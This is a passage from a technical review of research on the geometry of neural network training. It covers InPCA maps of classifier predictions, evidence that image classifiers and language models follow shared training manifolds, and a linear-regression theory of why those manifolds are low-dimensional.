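The distance between a run and a copy with every second checkpoint removed is now almost zero, and the small remainder comes from interpolation. The measure deliberately ignores speed, so comparing how fast networks learn requires a separate plot of progress against updates. It also assumes that progress rises throughout the run. If a network falls back and recovers, it passes the same progress value more than once, and the formula does not specify which of those checkpoints to use.

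### Adding a model to an existing map

A new model $w$ does not require a new map. Its divergences from the $m$ existing models are enough, after centring with the means already in use:

$$W_{wu}=-\tfrac12\big(d_B(P_w,P_u)-\bar d_w-\bar d_u+\bar d\big),\qquad X_{wk}=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\Lambda_k)}{\sqrt{|\Lambda_k|}}\sum_u W_{wu}U_{uk}.$$

Here $\bar d_w$ and $\bar d_u$ are the average divergences of $w$ and $u$ from the existing models, and $\bar d$ is the average of the whole table. Mao and colleagues' printed formula omits the sign. Without it, the model's coordinate on every negative axis would have the wrong sign.

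Suppose a fourth model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7. Its coordinates are 0.151 on the positive axis and −0.044 on the negative one, which place it between the models with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Its divergences from the three existing models are all about 0.0002 too small on the map. The map would need another axis to correct this error, so new models fit well only if they vary in roughly the same ways as the old ones.

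This makes it possible to build a map from some of the models and add the rest with little extra computation. The full table for the 151,407 models on CIFAR-10 has about 23 billion entries. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to place deep networks in a map built only from linear ones, to test how similar the two groups are.

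The 2024 study also placed predictions for test images in a map built from training images. This is harder to justify because the two sets of predictions are for different images. Ten axes preserved 52 percent of the pairwise distances between the test predictions, compared with 56 percent in a map built from the test predictions themselves. The training map was therefore only slightly less accurate, although neither map was especially accurate by this measure.

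Using fewer images also saves computation. The CIFAR-10 map looked much the same with only 500 of the 50,000 training images, but maps made from small samples of test images were more diffuse.

### Coins, magnets and universes

*Visualizing theory space* (2017) presented an early version of the method, with real components and imaginary ones that came from negative eigenvalues. Quinn and colleagues then developed InPCA using the Ising model, in which each point of a grid is a small magnet pointing up or down. A 2 × 2 grid has 16 configurations and a 4 × 4 grid has 65,536. In an ordinary Euclidean embedding, the 4 × 4 model's predictions wrapped around a sphere and became hard to tell apart. InPCA laid out the 2 × 2 model as a two-dimensional surface, matching its two parameters.

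Their simplest example was a biased coin. A coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails are infinitely far apart, because they have no possible result in common. Yet each is a finite distance from a fair coin. No arrangement of points on paper can show these distances, but InPCA can. Its two main axes are a positive one for the bias and a negative one for the variance.

For the cosmic microwave background, Quinn and colleagues sampled 50,000 settings of a six-parameter cosmological model and gave the same distances to InPCA, t-SNE and a diffusion map. In all three methods, the first axis followed the strength of early density fluctuations. InPCA's second axis followed the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, while the diffusion map's second axis followed a different parameter. Since the distances were the same, the methods must have caused the disagreement.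 Quinn and colleagues preferred InPCA's result because they had varied the Hubble constant over a wide range and expected it to show. That is reasonable, but it means the order of the axes depends on which models a researcher includes.

InPCA has no settings to tune, unlike t-SNE or a diffusion map, but its results depend on which models are included. Including some models twice, for example, moves the centre of the map and changes its axes, although the full pairwise distances stay the same.

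Teoh and colleagues replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with the symmetrised KL divergence and called the result isKL. They worked mainly with exponential families, a large class of models in which each parameter is paired with an average quantity. For a coin with probability $p$ of heads, the parameter is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the average is $p$ itself. The divergence between two models is the difference in the parameter, $a$, times the difference in the average, $b$, summed over all such pairs. Since

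$$ab=\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{a-b}{2}\Big)^2,$$

each pair supplies exactly one positive and one negative axis. The coin needs two axes in total, and the Ising model needs four, however large its grid. The team also gave explicit coordinates for an ideal gas, dice, least-squares fits and Gaussian curves.

This result does not guarantee a simple map for neural networks. Predictions for 50,000 images in ten classes have 450,000 free parameters, so isKL could need as many as 900,000 axes. isKL also puts truth infinitely far away, which stretches the end of every successful run. The Bhattacharyya distance to truth is finite, so a whole run is easier to show in one picture.

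### Language models on fixed texts

A language model gives probabilities to texts rather than to ten labels, and there are too many possible texts to list. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) therefore describes each model by the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to 10,000 fixed texts, each up to 1,024 bytes long. Because these probabilities are for whole texts, models can be compared even if they split text into tokens differently.

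The method subtracts each model's average from its list, then subtracts each text's average over the models. If $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the resulting lists for two models, then

$$\frac{\|q_i-q_j\|^2}{N}\approx 2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j).$$

The KL divergence is the extra message length needed to encode one model's texts with a code designed for another. Because the distance is Euclidean, the map has no negative axes, and the researchers could describe each of their 1,018 models separately instead of running every pair together.

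The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the texts. A few extremely improbable texts can distort it, so the researchers raised the lowest 2 percent of values to a floor. Centring also puts two models at the same point if their log-probabilities differ by the same amount on every text. The researchers made most of their pictures from the uncentred lists, which keep this difference.

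Kishino and colleagues used this method to study Pythia checkpoints, measuring divergences in bits per byte of text. Late in training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by about 0.01 to 0.05. Fully trained 410-million-parameter models with different random starts differed by about 0.1, and models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7. In a separate group of 50 popular models, storing the weights at 8-bit precision caused a median change of 0.44, which is surprisingly large compared with the effect of a new random start.

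These figures depend on the texts used. Different random samples from the same collection gave consistent results, but Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds of writing. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) adapts the method to prompt-response pairs, using the probability of each response given its prompt, and maps 552 models.

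## Do different networks train along the same manifold?

Image classifiers mostly train along the same manifold when their predictions are used as coordinates. Mao and colleagues found that networks of six designs, trained in many different ways, stay close to one thin region of prediction space as they move from uninformed to correct predictions. They call this region a manifold, meaning that a few coordinates can approximately locate any point in it. There is less evidence for language models, and some of it suggests that they don't share a manifold.

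### 2,296 ways to train a classifier

The main experiment trained six network designs on CIFAR-10. AllCNN, ConvMixer, a small ResNet and a much larger ResNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two were a fully connected network and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and uses attention to move information between them. The team varied the batch size, the weight decay and whether the training images were randomly flipped and cropped. The three optimisers were plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the previous step, and Adam. Each combination of settings had ten random starts.

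The study began with 3,120 configurations, counting each random start separately, and excluded 824 that failed, mainly because of numerical errors. The results therefore describe training that more or less worked. Failures were most common among the ViTs and large ResNets. The remaining 2,296 runs had about 70 checkpoints each, with more of them early in training, for a total of 151,407 models.

A smaller experiment used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It trained ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 from five random starts each, and a ViT from three. These 13 runs produced 792 models.

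| Predictions | Models | Explained stress, 3 axes | Explained stress, 50 axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 151,407 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 151,407 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 792 | 84% | 96% |

These figures are high for spaces with 90,000 to 50 million dimensions. The ImageNet figure is probably higher than the others partly because 13 runs can differ in fewer ways than 2,296 can.

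High explained stress doesn't show that the runs follow the same path, though. Runs that fanned out across a flat sheet would fit perfectly on two axes and still end up far apart. Showing that the paths are similar requires measuring the distances between them.

### How close the paths are

Mao and colleagues took the networks that reached zero training error and compared them at equal progress. Two different configurations were typically about 0.15 apart in Bhattacharyya distance, compared with 1.15 between ignorance and truth.

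Two networks that have each learned half of the training images perfectly and guess uniformly on the rest have the same loss and the same expected accuracy. They would be 1.15 apart if they had learned opposite halves, and about 0.58 apart if each had learned a random half. Real networks therefore agree much more than equal performance requires. But a distance of 0.15 is not negligible. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 50 percent on every image, and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes, is only 0.11 from one that guesses uniformly.

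Agreement at the start and end of training is expected, since nearly every network starts close to ignorance and every successful one ends close to truth. The middle of training is more informative, because networks could have learned the images in very different orders.

Architecture affects the training path most. Grouping the runs by distance put the convolutional designs in one large cluster and the fully connected networks and ViTs in another. Within each cluster, the runs were about 0.1 apart on average. The small and large ResNets followed similar paths, even though the large one has about 150 times as many weights.

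The optimiser had the second-largest effect. Among the convolutional networks, runs with Adam resembled one another more than they resembled runs with SGD. For the fully connected networks and ViTs, flipping and cropping the training images mattered more than the choice of optimiser. Weight decay, batch size and learning rate had little effect. However, the team scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, a common way to make training with different batch sizes behave alike, so the experiment provides less evidence about the effect of changing the learning rate alone.

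Random starts mattered least. At equal progress, a network was typically about 0.05 from the average prediction of the runs that shared its settings, and almost all the configurations were farther apart than that. This comparison understates the effect of random starts, because two runs are usually farther from each other than from their average. For similar predictions, Bhattacharyya distance behaves roughly like a squared distance, and if that holds here, two random starts would be about 0.1 apart. The distances between configurations are calculated from averages over random starts, which smooth out this variation.

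### Disagreement on new images

The paths differ more on test images, which the networks did not train on. All six designs had a median training error of 1.5 percent or less, but their median test errors ranged from 9.6 percent for the large ResNet to 39.7 percent for the fully connected network. Among networks with at most 10 percent training error, runs ended no more than 0.02 from truth on the training images but up to 0.58 from it on the test images.

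The fully connected networks and the ViTs each split into two branches, one for runs with flipped and cropped images and one for runs without. The difference was minor for convolutional networks.

Mao and colleagues say in their main text that all fully connected networks make the same kind of mistakes, but they report in their appendix that such networks could make very different predictions from one another at test errors of 30 to 40 percent. The claim is safer for convolutional networks such as ConvMixer, whose predictions stayed similar at intermediate test errors.

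Much of this disagreement doesn't appear in progress. Progress correlates with test error ($R^2=0.88$) almost as closely as with training error, and progress on the training images almost determines progress on the test images ($R^2=0.99$). These correlations cover whole runs, from near-random guessing to the finished network, so they don't show that we can use progress to tell which of two finished networks is better. At low error, AllCNN shows less progress than its error would suggest, and the large ResNet shows more.

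### Runs that leave the path

Some models were far from the shared path. Mao and colleagues examined those at a distance of more than 2 from truth, which corresponds to a loss above 4. Uniform guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so these networks must have been confidently wrong on many images.

Early in training, most of the strays came from SGD, with or without momentum, and large batches. These made up about 35 percent of the total. Adam accounted for most of the later ones, about 55 percent of the total. None were AllCNNs. The team speculated that this could be related to Adam's poorer test accuracy on images but did not test the idea.

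The shared manifold describes where training usually goes, but a network can stray from it and recover. About 1,500 models in a cloud near ignorance had 90 percent error. They came from 370 runs, or roughly one in six, and over half of those networks eventually reached zero training error.

None of the runs followed the geodesic, the shortest path from ignorance to truth. On training images, the networks started near it, moved away in the middle and came back towards the end. AllCNN stayed closest to it and the large ResNet moved farthest away. On test images the networks did not come back, because they never got every label right. One likely reason they left the geodesic is that networks learn easy images earlier than confusing ones, while along the geodesic every image is learned at the same rate.

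### Larger networks and random labels

After the same number of weight updates, the large ResNet had made more progress than the small one on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 had made more than ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger networks make the same kind of predictions as smaller ones but learn faster. They are faster per update, and each update takes more computation in a larger network.

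They also suggest that better training methods might let small networks match the test error of large ones. This is more speculative, because a small network that follows part of a large network's path may not be able to follow the rest. The median test error was 17.6 percent for the small ResNet and 9.6 percent for the large one.

The team also started networks far from ignorance by training them to fit random labels on the CIFAR-10 images, then switching to the real labels. They used three sets of random labels and ten random starts, but only for AllCNN with plain SGD.

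The direct route from a set of random labels to truth stays at least 0.83 from ignorance, but the networks that started from random labels came within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance, as if they were partly unlearning the false labels. By a progress of about 0.27, usually within three epochs, most were less than 0.15 from networks that had started at ignorance as usual. Two configurations are typically 0.15 apart, so "rejoining" the path means getting about as close to it as a network with different training settings would be.

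On test images, the networks came close to the normal path in mid-training, then left it again and finished with higher error. Their early training on false labels evidently still affected how they handled new images, even after their predictions on the training images had become ordinary.

### Why the weights need not share a manifold

This does not imply that the weights of different networks follow a common path, even for networks with the same design. Mao and colleagues checked this by applying PCA to the weights from runs that differed only in their random starts. The share of variance that the top few axes explained fell in proportion to the number of starts.

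We would expect that if each run moved in its own directions. Suppose every run moves mostly along one line, and the lines of different runs are at right angles. One axis is enough for one run, but ten runs need ten axes, each explaining about a tenth of the variance. Some of the observed spread may come from the arbitrary numbering of hidden units, since the team does not mention first matching units between runs.

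A simple path in weight space can also produce a complicated one in prediction space. For example, a network with one adjustable weight might change its answer on a different image at each of 100 values of that weight. As the weight increases, it moves along a straight line, but the network's predictions turn in a new direction at each change, so their path spans 100 dimensions. Some earlier studies found that the weights of a single run lie close to a space with only a few dimensions, but that finding neither implies that different networks' predictions share a manifold nor follows from it.

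Language models show the same separation between weights and predictions. To plot the weight trajectories of five sizes of Pythia, Kishino and colleagues had to make a separate t-SNE map for each size. They then centred the maps and rotated one by 180 degrees so that the runs pointed roughly the same way, but the relative positions of the runs still had no meaning.

Late in training, the outputs of these models change much more slowly than their weights, but the difference depends on model size. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the divergence between outputs grew as the number of steps to the power 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.33 for the largest. The largest model's outputs were therefore less settled, although its weights drifted in about the same way as the smallest model's.

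### Language models learning from a prompt

In *Density Estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) used InPCA to study how language models learn within a prompt, while their weights stay fixed. They gave LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn from a hidden distribution and recorded the probability that each model gave to every possible next number. Each point on their map represents a model's probabilities after a certain number of examples.

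With no examples, the models' predictions were close to uniform, and they moved towards the true distribution as the list of numbers grew. All the models took similar paths, which lay between those of two standard statistical methods, kernel density estimation and a Bayesian histogram. Kernel density estimation puts a smooth bump over each observed number and adds the bumps together. A Bayesian histogram counts how often each number appears, starting each count at one. Liu and colleagues reproduced much of the models' behaviour with a kernel method whose bumps change in width and shape as more numbers arrive.

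Two axes kept about 90 percent of the variance, but this figure isn't comparable with the 76 percent explained stress for CIFAR-10, and the distance is also different. Each prediction is a single distribution over 100 numbers, so the Hellinger distance doesn't saturate as it would over thousands of images. Squared Hellinger distances are ordinary squared distances between square-root probabilities, so there are no negative axes and the method reduces to classical MDS.

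The task makes some similarity between the paths likely, because all the models started near the same uniform guess, received the same kind of evidence and had the same simple target. The result is about how trained models use examples, and it doesn't show that they took similar paths during training.

### Has anyone shown this for large language models?

Nobody appears to have shown that large language models train along the same manifold, as Mao and colleagues did for image classifiers. Showing this would require placing checkpoints from many designs and training settings in one prediction space and measuring the distances between their paths at equal progress. Existing studies each do part of this.

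Kishino and colleagues came closest to answering this question by running a joint PCA on checkpoints from five sizes of Pythia, using the probabilities each checkpoint gave to the same set of texts. The five sizes followed overlapping paths along the top components and separated in the lower ones. Centring removes any improvement that is equal on every text, so the overlap can't come simply from the models all getting better on average.

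The overlap may still come largely from the beginning of training. During the first 1,430 steps, when the learning rate was rising, consecutive checkpoints mostly differed by more than 10 bits per byte, far more than the finished models of different sizes differed from one another. PCA puts the largest movements on its first axes, so the models' paths could overlap there even if the models later learned different things. All five models also belong to one family and were trained on the same text.

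The t-SNE pictures of the same runs look different because t-SNE emphasises local detail. In three dimensions, the late part of one run seemed to form a spiral, but its turns became longer when the researchers increased perplexity, the setting that controls how many neighbours t-SNE uses. They concluded that the spiral was mainly an artefact.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covers more varied designs, with more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. During training, every model's predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences.

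They also trained 18 models of their own, six random seeds for each of three designs: a transformer, a recurrent network called RWKV, and Mamba, which carries information forward in a compact running state. For each seed, the three designs were trained on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

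This is good evidence that the designs learn broadly similar things in a similar order, at least over the 4,000 steps of those runs. It is weaker evidence that they are close in prediction space, because correlation ignores some differences in confidence. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) notes that two models that predict from word frequencies alone can correlate almost perfectly even if one is much more confident than the other.

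Fehlauer and colleagues instead measured the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions, and found a less consistent pattern. They compared five random seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Up to about step 16, all the models gave nearly uniform predictions. Their predictions then became much more alike until step 256, as the models learned word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions diverged sharply as the models began to use context, although their loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest never did, and finished about as far apart as they had started.

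Models trained from different seeds made the most similar predictions for frequent words and function words such as "the". For rare tokens, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at initialisation.

This differs from the image classifiers, where runs from different random starts stayed about equally close throughout training. Timing could explain part of the difference. Fehlauer's team compared models at the same training step, so two seeds on the same path would seem to separate if one moved slightly ahead during a period of rapid change. Mao's team removed such timing differences by comparing models at equal progress. Timing is a less convincing explanation for the small models, which were still far apart at the end of training, when their outputs would normally be changing slowly.

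The figures for the 410-million-parameter model may also overstate the disagreement, because its five seeds include seed 3, one of the two unusual runs that Kishino and colleagues left out. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs.

A more basic difference is that text has no equivalent of the truth used in the image experiments. Each training image has one correct label, so every successful classifier ends near the same point. A sentence can continue in many reasonable ways, and two good models can divide the probability among those continuations differently. Even if perfect training would make all the models agree, small ones stop well short of it.

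A proper test is feasible. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* supplies a suitable distance, and Michaelov and colleagues have released their Mamba and RWKV checkpoints. Kishino's team needed about ten minutes on one graphics processor to score a checkpoint with 7 billion parameters, so the 154 checkpoints of a full Pythia run would take roughly a day. The harder part is defining progress without a truth point. The outcome is also hard to predict from the image results, because Mao and colleagues later found that the shared manifold in linear networks depends critically on the structure of the task.

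## Why is the manifold low-dimensional?

Predictions for the CIFAR-10 training images could vary in 450,000 dimensions, yet three axes gave an explained stress of 76 percent for the networks Mao and colleagues trained. One possible explanation is that the networks are unable to make most sets of predictions. Another is that their training paths look alike mainly because they all start near equal probabilities for every class and end near the correct labels. The networks might also learn the same easy images first, or the images might vary mostly in a few directions, which would limit what a network can learn quickly. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the last two are closely linked.

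### Limited flexibility

Physicists already had an explanation for thin, ribbon-like sets of predictions in other models. Suppose a model predicts a smooth curve between $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Its Taylor series writes the curve as a sum of powers,

$$f(x,w)=\sum_k \varphi_k(w)\,x^k,$$

and for a smooth enough model the coefficients shrink at least as fast as $R^{-k}$, for some $R$ above 1. If $R=2$, the limit on each coefficient is half the limit on the one before. However many weights the model has, the higher powers barely affect its predictions. The possible predictions therefore form a hyper-ribbon, a shape that is long in one direction, narrower in the next, and narrower again in each one after that. Hayden, Alemi and Sethna, in *Geometrical structure of Neural Networks*, reported a similar hierarchy of widths for two older kinds of network that had learned handwritten digits.

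Limited flexibility can't explain why modern classifiers visit so little of prediction space during training, though. Mao and colleagues point out that a large enough network can fit any labels, even random ones, so the predictions it could make fill the whole space.

### How much comes from common ends?

Imagine 100 runs in ordinary Euclidean space that all go from the same start to the same end, one unit away. Each run bulges sideways in its own direction, at right angles to the bulges of all the others. At progress $s$, run $i$ is at

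$$x_i(s)=s\,e_0+0.36\,\sin(\pi s)\,e_i,$$

where $e_0$ points from start to end and $e_i$ is the run's own direction. With a bulge of 0.36, the average squared distance between two runs at equal progress is 0.13. The CIFAR-10 configurations were about as far apart, relative to the distance from ignorance to truth.

These imaginary runs share only their start and end points. With evenly spaced checkpoints, a single axis still has an explained variance of 56 percent and an explained stress of 92 percent. Each of the 100 bulges has a small eigenvalue, so they barely affect explained stress. The comparison with real networks is rough, because prediction space is not Euclidean and some real runs strayed a long way. But it shows that high explained stress is weak evidence that networks share more than a start and an end.

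The same problem affects an argument about the geodesic, the direct path from ignorance to truth. Mao and colleagues found that the leading axes also capture most of this path, although no network followed it. They took this to suggest that the low dimension is not simply a result of gradient-based training. However, the geodesic has the same endpoints as the runs, and the square roots of the probabilities at each point along it are a weighted sum of the square roots at those endpoints. A map that includes both endpoints should therefore capture much of the geodesic whatever the training algorithm.

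### Rebuilding the map from four points

A better test is whether the runs bend in the same direction between their ends. Mao and colleagues tried to rebuild their map from just four points: ignorance, truth, an average of models early in training and an average of models late in training. For the averages, they gave each model $P'$ a weight that depends on how close its progress $s_{P'}$ is to a chosen value $s$:

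$$P_s=\frac1Z\sum_{P'}\exp\left(-\frac{(s_{P'}-s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)P'.$$

Here $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. Four points define at most three axes. The team made an InPCA map from the four points alone, then placed the original models in it by their distances from those points.

To judge the result, they compared the distances on the map, $\hat D_{ij}$, with the true distances $D_{ij}$:

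$$1-\frac{\sum_{ij}|D_{ij}-\hat D_{ij}|}{\sum_{ij}D_{ij}}.$$

Unlike explained stress, this measure does not square the eigenvalues. For the hypothetical runs with separate bulges, one axis scores only 56 percent. Adding the two averages would hardly help, because averaging 100 bulges in different directions nearly cancels them.

The real networks did much better. In a first test on AllCNN networks trained with three optimisers, averages at progress 0.3 and 0.7 preserved the distances about as well as the original map did. A second test used nearly all the CIFAR-10 models, with averages at 0.2 and 0.8. The three new axes preserved about as much of the distances as the first eight axes of the original map, a share that Mao and colleagues describe as very high. After they rotated and shifted one map to fit the other, the typical difference in position was 0.06.

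This is good evidence that the runs share a bend as well as their ends. But the two averages come from the same models that the map displays, so the result summarizes known runs and does not predict new ones. The second test also excluded models more than 2 units from truth, which removed most of the outliers. The averages need not resemble any real network, either. In a separate check on one AllCNN configuration, the ordinary average of 30 random starts lay visibly off the manifold.

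Mao and colleagues suggest that the early average represents learning easy images and the late one learning the hardest. They did not check which images changed between the four points. Mao's doctoral thesis, *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2025), still lists the meaning of these reference points as an open question.

### Easy images and the spectrum of the data

Independent evidence also suggests that networks learn images in a similar order. In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) scored each image by how often a group of networks classified it correctly, averaged over all of training, so images learned early have high scores. The scores from linear networks, which can only add up weighted pixel values, had a correlation of 0.85 with those from convolutional networks.

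The order seems to depend partly on the spectrum of the data, the list of PCA eigenvalues for the images. If the eigenvalues fall geometrically, the data are sloppy. Mao and colleagues found roughly this pattern in CIFAR-10 pixels, numerical representations of Wikipedia text and recordings of birds.

Hacohen and Weinshall calculated how many of the leading PCA directions a linear classifier needs to classify each image correctly. Convolutional networks usually learned an image earlier if it needed fewer directions, with a correlation of −0.93. They also reduced the test images to their first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions. With 1 or 10 directions, the networks' accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then fell, while with 100 or 1,000 it kept rising. The networks apparently relied on the leading directions early in training and on finer detail later.

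To test whether the spectrum causes the shared order, they whitened the images, rescaling them so that every direction has the same spread. Two groups of linear networks then no longer agreed on the order, but two groups of VGG-19 networks, which are deep and convolutional, still mostly did. The VGG-19 networks' agreement fell by about half for the fifth of images they learned fastest. The spectrum therefore explains the order in linear networks but only part of it in deep ones, mainly near the start. Whitening also magnifies directions with little spread, which may be mostly noise, so some of the lost agreement could come from noisier images.

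Learning images in the same order would keep the training runs close together, but the number of dimensions their common path spans also depends on how many images a network learns at about the same time.

The labels don't need to contain a learnable pattern either. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, the training runs had a low-dimensional map even while the networks were fitting random labels. After the switch to the real labels, three axes had an explained stress of more than 87 percent. But the experiment used only three sets of random labels, so the runs again had few distinct endpoints.

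### Synthetic data with and without a steep spectrum

Mao and colleagues made artificial inputs with 200 dimensions to separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point. In the sloppy version, each eigenvalue was about 39 percent smaller than the one before. In the isotropic version, all directions had nearly the same spread. A small network with random weights, called the teacher, labelled 5,000 training inputs with five classes. The team then trained 160 other networks to reproduce the labels, varying the depth, optimiser, batch size, weight decay and random start.

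According to the main text, ten axes had an explained stress of 87 percent for both kinds of data when the networks started near ignorance. The appendix gives 99 percent for what appears to be the same experiment, with slightly lower values for sloppier data. By either figure, high explained stress did not require a steep spectrum.

The team also started networks from ten separate points far from ignorance, using large initial weights that made their first predictions very confident. Ten axes still had an explained stress of 85 percent for both kinds of data. This is weaker evidence of a low-dimensional manifold than it appears, because ten starting points and one end point span at most ten dimensions. In Euclidean space, ten axes could represent straight lines from every start to truth without error.

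The input spectrum had a clearer effect on the networks' training paths. Networks from different starting points soon joined the same path when trained on sloppy inputs, but stayed more clearly apart when trained on isotropic inputs. The first three axes also captured less of the stress in the isotropic case.

Mao and colleagues also compared 200 networks with one another at the start of training and after 0.5 percent of it. The networks did not lie close to a low-dimensional surface at either point, for either kind of data. The low dimension therefore came mainly from how the networks changed during training.

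They conclude that the structure of typical data and the usual start near ignorance both contribute. The results support this as an explanation of why runs merge, but are less informative about the number of dimensions, because the stress explained by ten axes barely changed when the team altered either factor.

### Linear regression, one direction at a time

Mao and colleagues later worked out the mathematics for linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Take $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and targets $y_i$, and let $r(t)$ be the list of errors, prediction minus target, after $t$ steps of gradient descent. If training minimises the squared error with step size $\alpha$, then

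$$r(t)=(I-\alpha K)^t\,r(0),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{n}.$$

Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the examples, and training shrinks each pattern separately. Each step multiplies the error along eigenvector $i$ by $1-\alpha\lambda_i$, so patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first.

Suppose there are only two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.01, with $\alpha=0.5$, and the error starts at 1 in both directions. Each step halves the first error and reduces the second by half a percent. The last column below gives the variance explained by the first PCA axis, with a checkpoint at every step.

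| Steps | Error left, fast direction | Error left, slow direction | First axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.61 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 98% |

The path is shaped like an L. A run of 10 steps covers only the first leg, so it looks like a straight line. After 100 steps the checkpoints cover both legs, so describing them takes two axes. After 1,000 steps almost all of them lie on the second leg, so one axis is nearly enough again, though it points in a different direction. The apparent dimension depends on when training stops and when the researcher saves checkpoints, even though the data and the equation stay the same.

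### From one run to many

To study many runs at once, Mao and colleagues drew the initial weights at random with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. They then calculated the covariance matrix whose eigenvectors are the PCA axes. With $A=I-\alpha K$ and infinitely many runs, the matrix is

$$P(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^t yy^{T}A^t+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^tKA^t-\bar r\bar r^{T}.$$

The first term comes from the targets and describes the path all the runs would follow if their initial predictions were zero. The second comes from the initial weights and describes how the differences between runs fade. The third subtracts the average error $\bar r$, as PCA always does.

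The team proved a bound showing that the eigenvalues of the target term fall quickly. Suppose there are 50 examples and the eigenvalues of $K$ are $e^{-(i-1)c}$ with $c = 0.2$, so the largest is about 18,000 times the smallest. The bound then limits the eleventh eigenvalue of the target term to about 6 percent of the first. It holds for any labels and any number of steps, and in their experiments the eigenvalues typically fell about twice as fast.

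Surprisingly, a steeper spectrum makes this bound weaker. With the flattest spectrum, where all the eigenvalues of $K$ are equal, every error shrinks at the same rate, so each run follows a straight line to the targets and needs only one dimension. This may be why the isotropic synthetic data had slightly higher explained stress when the networks started near ignorance.

A steep spectrum helps by limiting the differences between runs. Random weights produce initial predictions that vary most in the leading directions of the data. With a slope of 0.5, the first five directions contain 92 percent of this variation, compared with 10 percent for any five directions when all 50 eigenvalues are equal. Training also removes differences fastest in the leading directions, so runs on sloppy data merge early.

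Longer training reduces this advantage. Differences in the slow directions are small at first but take a long time to disappear. In a long enough run, each slow direction contributes about $\sigma_w^2/2\alpha$ to the summed variation, however small its eigenvalue, so the differences between runs spread over more dimensions.

### When to expect a thin ribbon

The shape therefore depends on the slope $c$, the number of steps $T$, and the ratio $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$, where $\sigma_*$ is the typical size of the weights that generated the targets. Mao and colleagues varied all three and counted how many dimensions they needed to explain 95 percent of the variance.

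When the initial weights were small compared with the target weights, a few dimensions were enough for most spectral slopes and training times. At target-to-initial weight ratios above about 9, a continuous region of these settings needed fewer than three dimensions. Even with small initial weights, more dimensions were needed along a line where $\log T$ grows in proportion to $c$. The paper attributes this to the changing balance between the target and initial-weight terms. With large initial weights and a shallow spectrum, the runs needed many dimensions at every training time. A steep spectrum with little training gave few dimensions, partly because the models had not yet fitted the data.

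Mao and colleagues place most of their image classifiers in the region with small initial weights. They place the networks that started from random labels or from confident predictions in the other regions, and cite them as cases where the manifold is not low-dimensional. This seems to conflict with their earlier paper, which described the same runs as effectively low-dimensional. Different thresholds may explain part of the disagreement, because 95 percent of the variance is a stricter requirement than 85 percent explained stress.

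The theory extends to stochastic gradient descent if random batches act like Gaussian noise. For batches of $b$ examples, the noise raises the bound on the leading eigenvalues by at most $\alpha/b$ divided by the squared length of the target list. The equation for weight decay leaves out a constant pull towards zero weights, so it wrongly implies that the errors still vanish. The omission matters little because the distance from the new resting point follows the same kind of equation.

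The theory also covers kernel methods, which replace the dot product $x_i\cdot x_j$ with another fixed measure of similarity. The errors then obey the same equation. Mao and colleagues combined runs from $M$ different kernels to imitate different network designs. The eigenvalues still fall, but the bound on how fast they fall is weaker by a factor of $M$, so each kernel could use its own directions. The result can explain why a mixed group of networks needs few dimensions, but not why different designs follow nearly the same path.

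### From linear models to deep networks

The proof covers linear regression and fixed kernels with squared error, whereas the image classifiers output probabilities and use a different loss. More importantly, $K$ is constant in the theory but changes as a deep network learns. Mao shows that $K$ changes even in a network with two linear layers, where it depends on the current weights, so the equation for the errors is no longer linear.

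Extremely wide networks are an exception, since $K$ can stay almost constant if the network is initialized suitably. But the network's internal features then hardly change during training, and most researchers think that learning useful features is central to deep learning's success.

Hacohen and Weinshall proved that, early in training, a deep linear network with very wide layers learns each direction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, just as linear regression does. Their proof for the nonlinear units common in real networks covers only two-layer networks at the beginning of training, and it assumes that both the data and the initial weights are symmetric.

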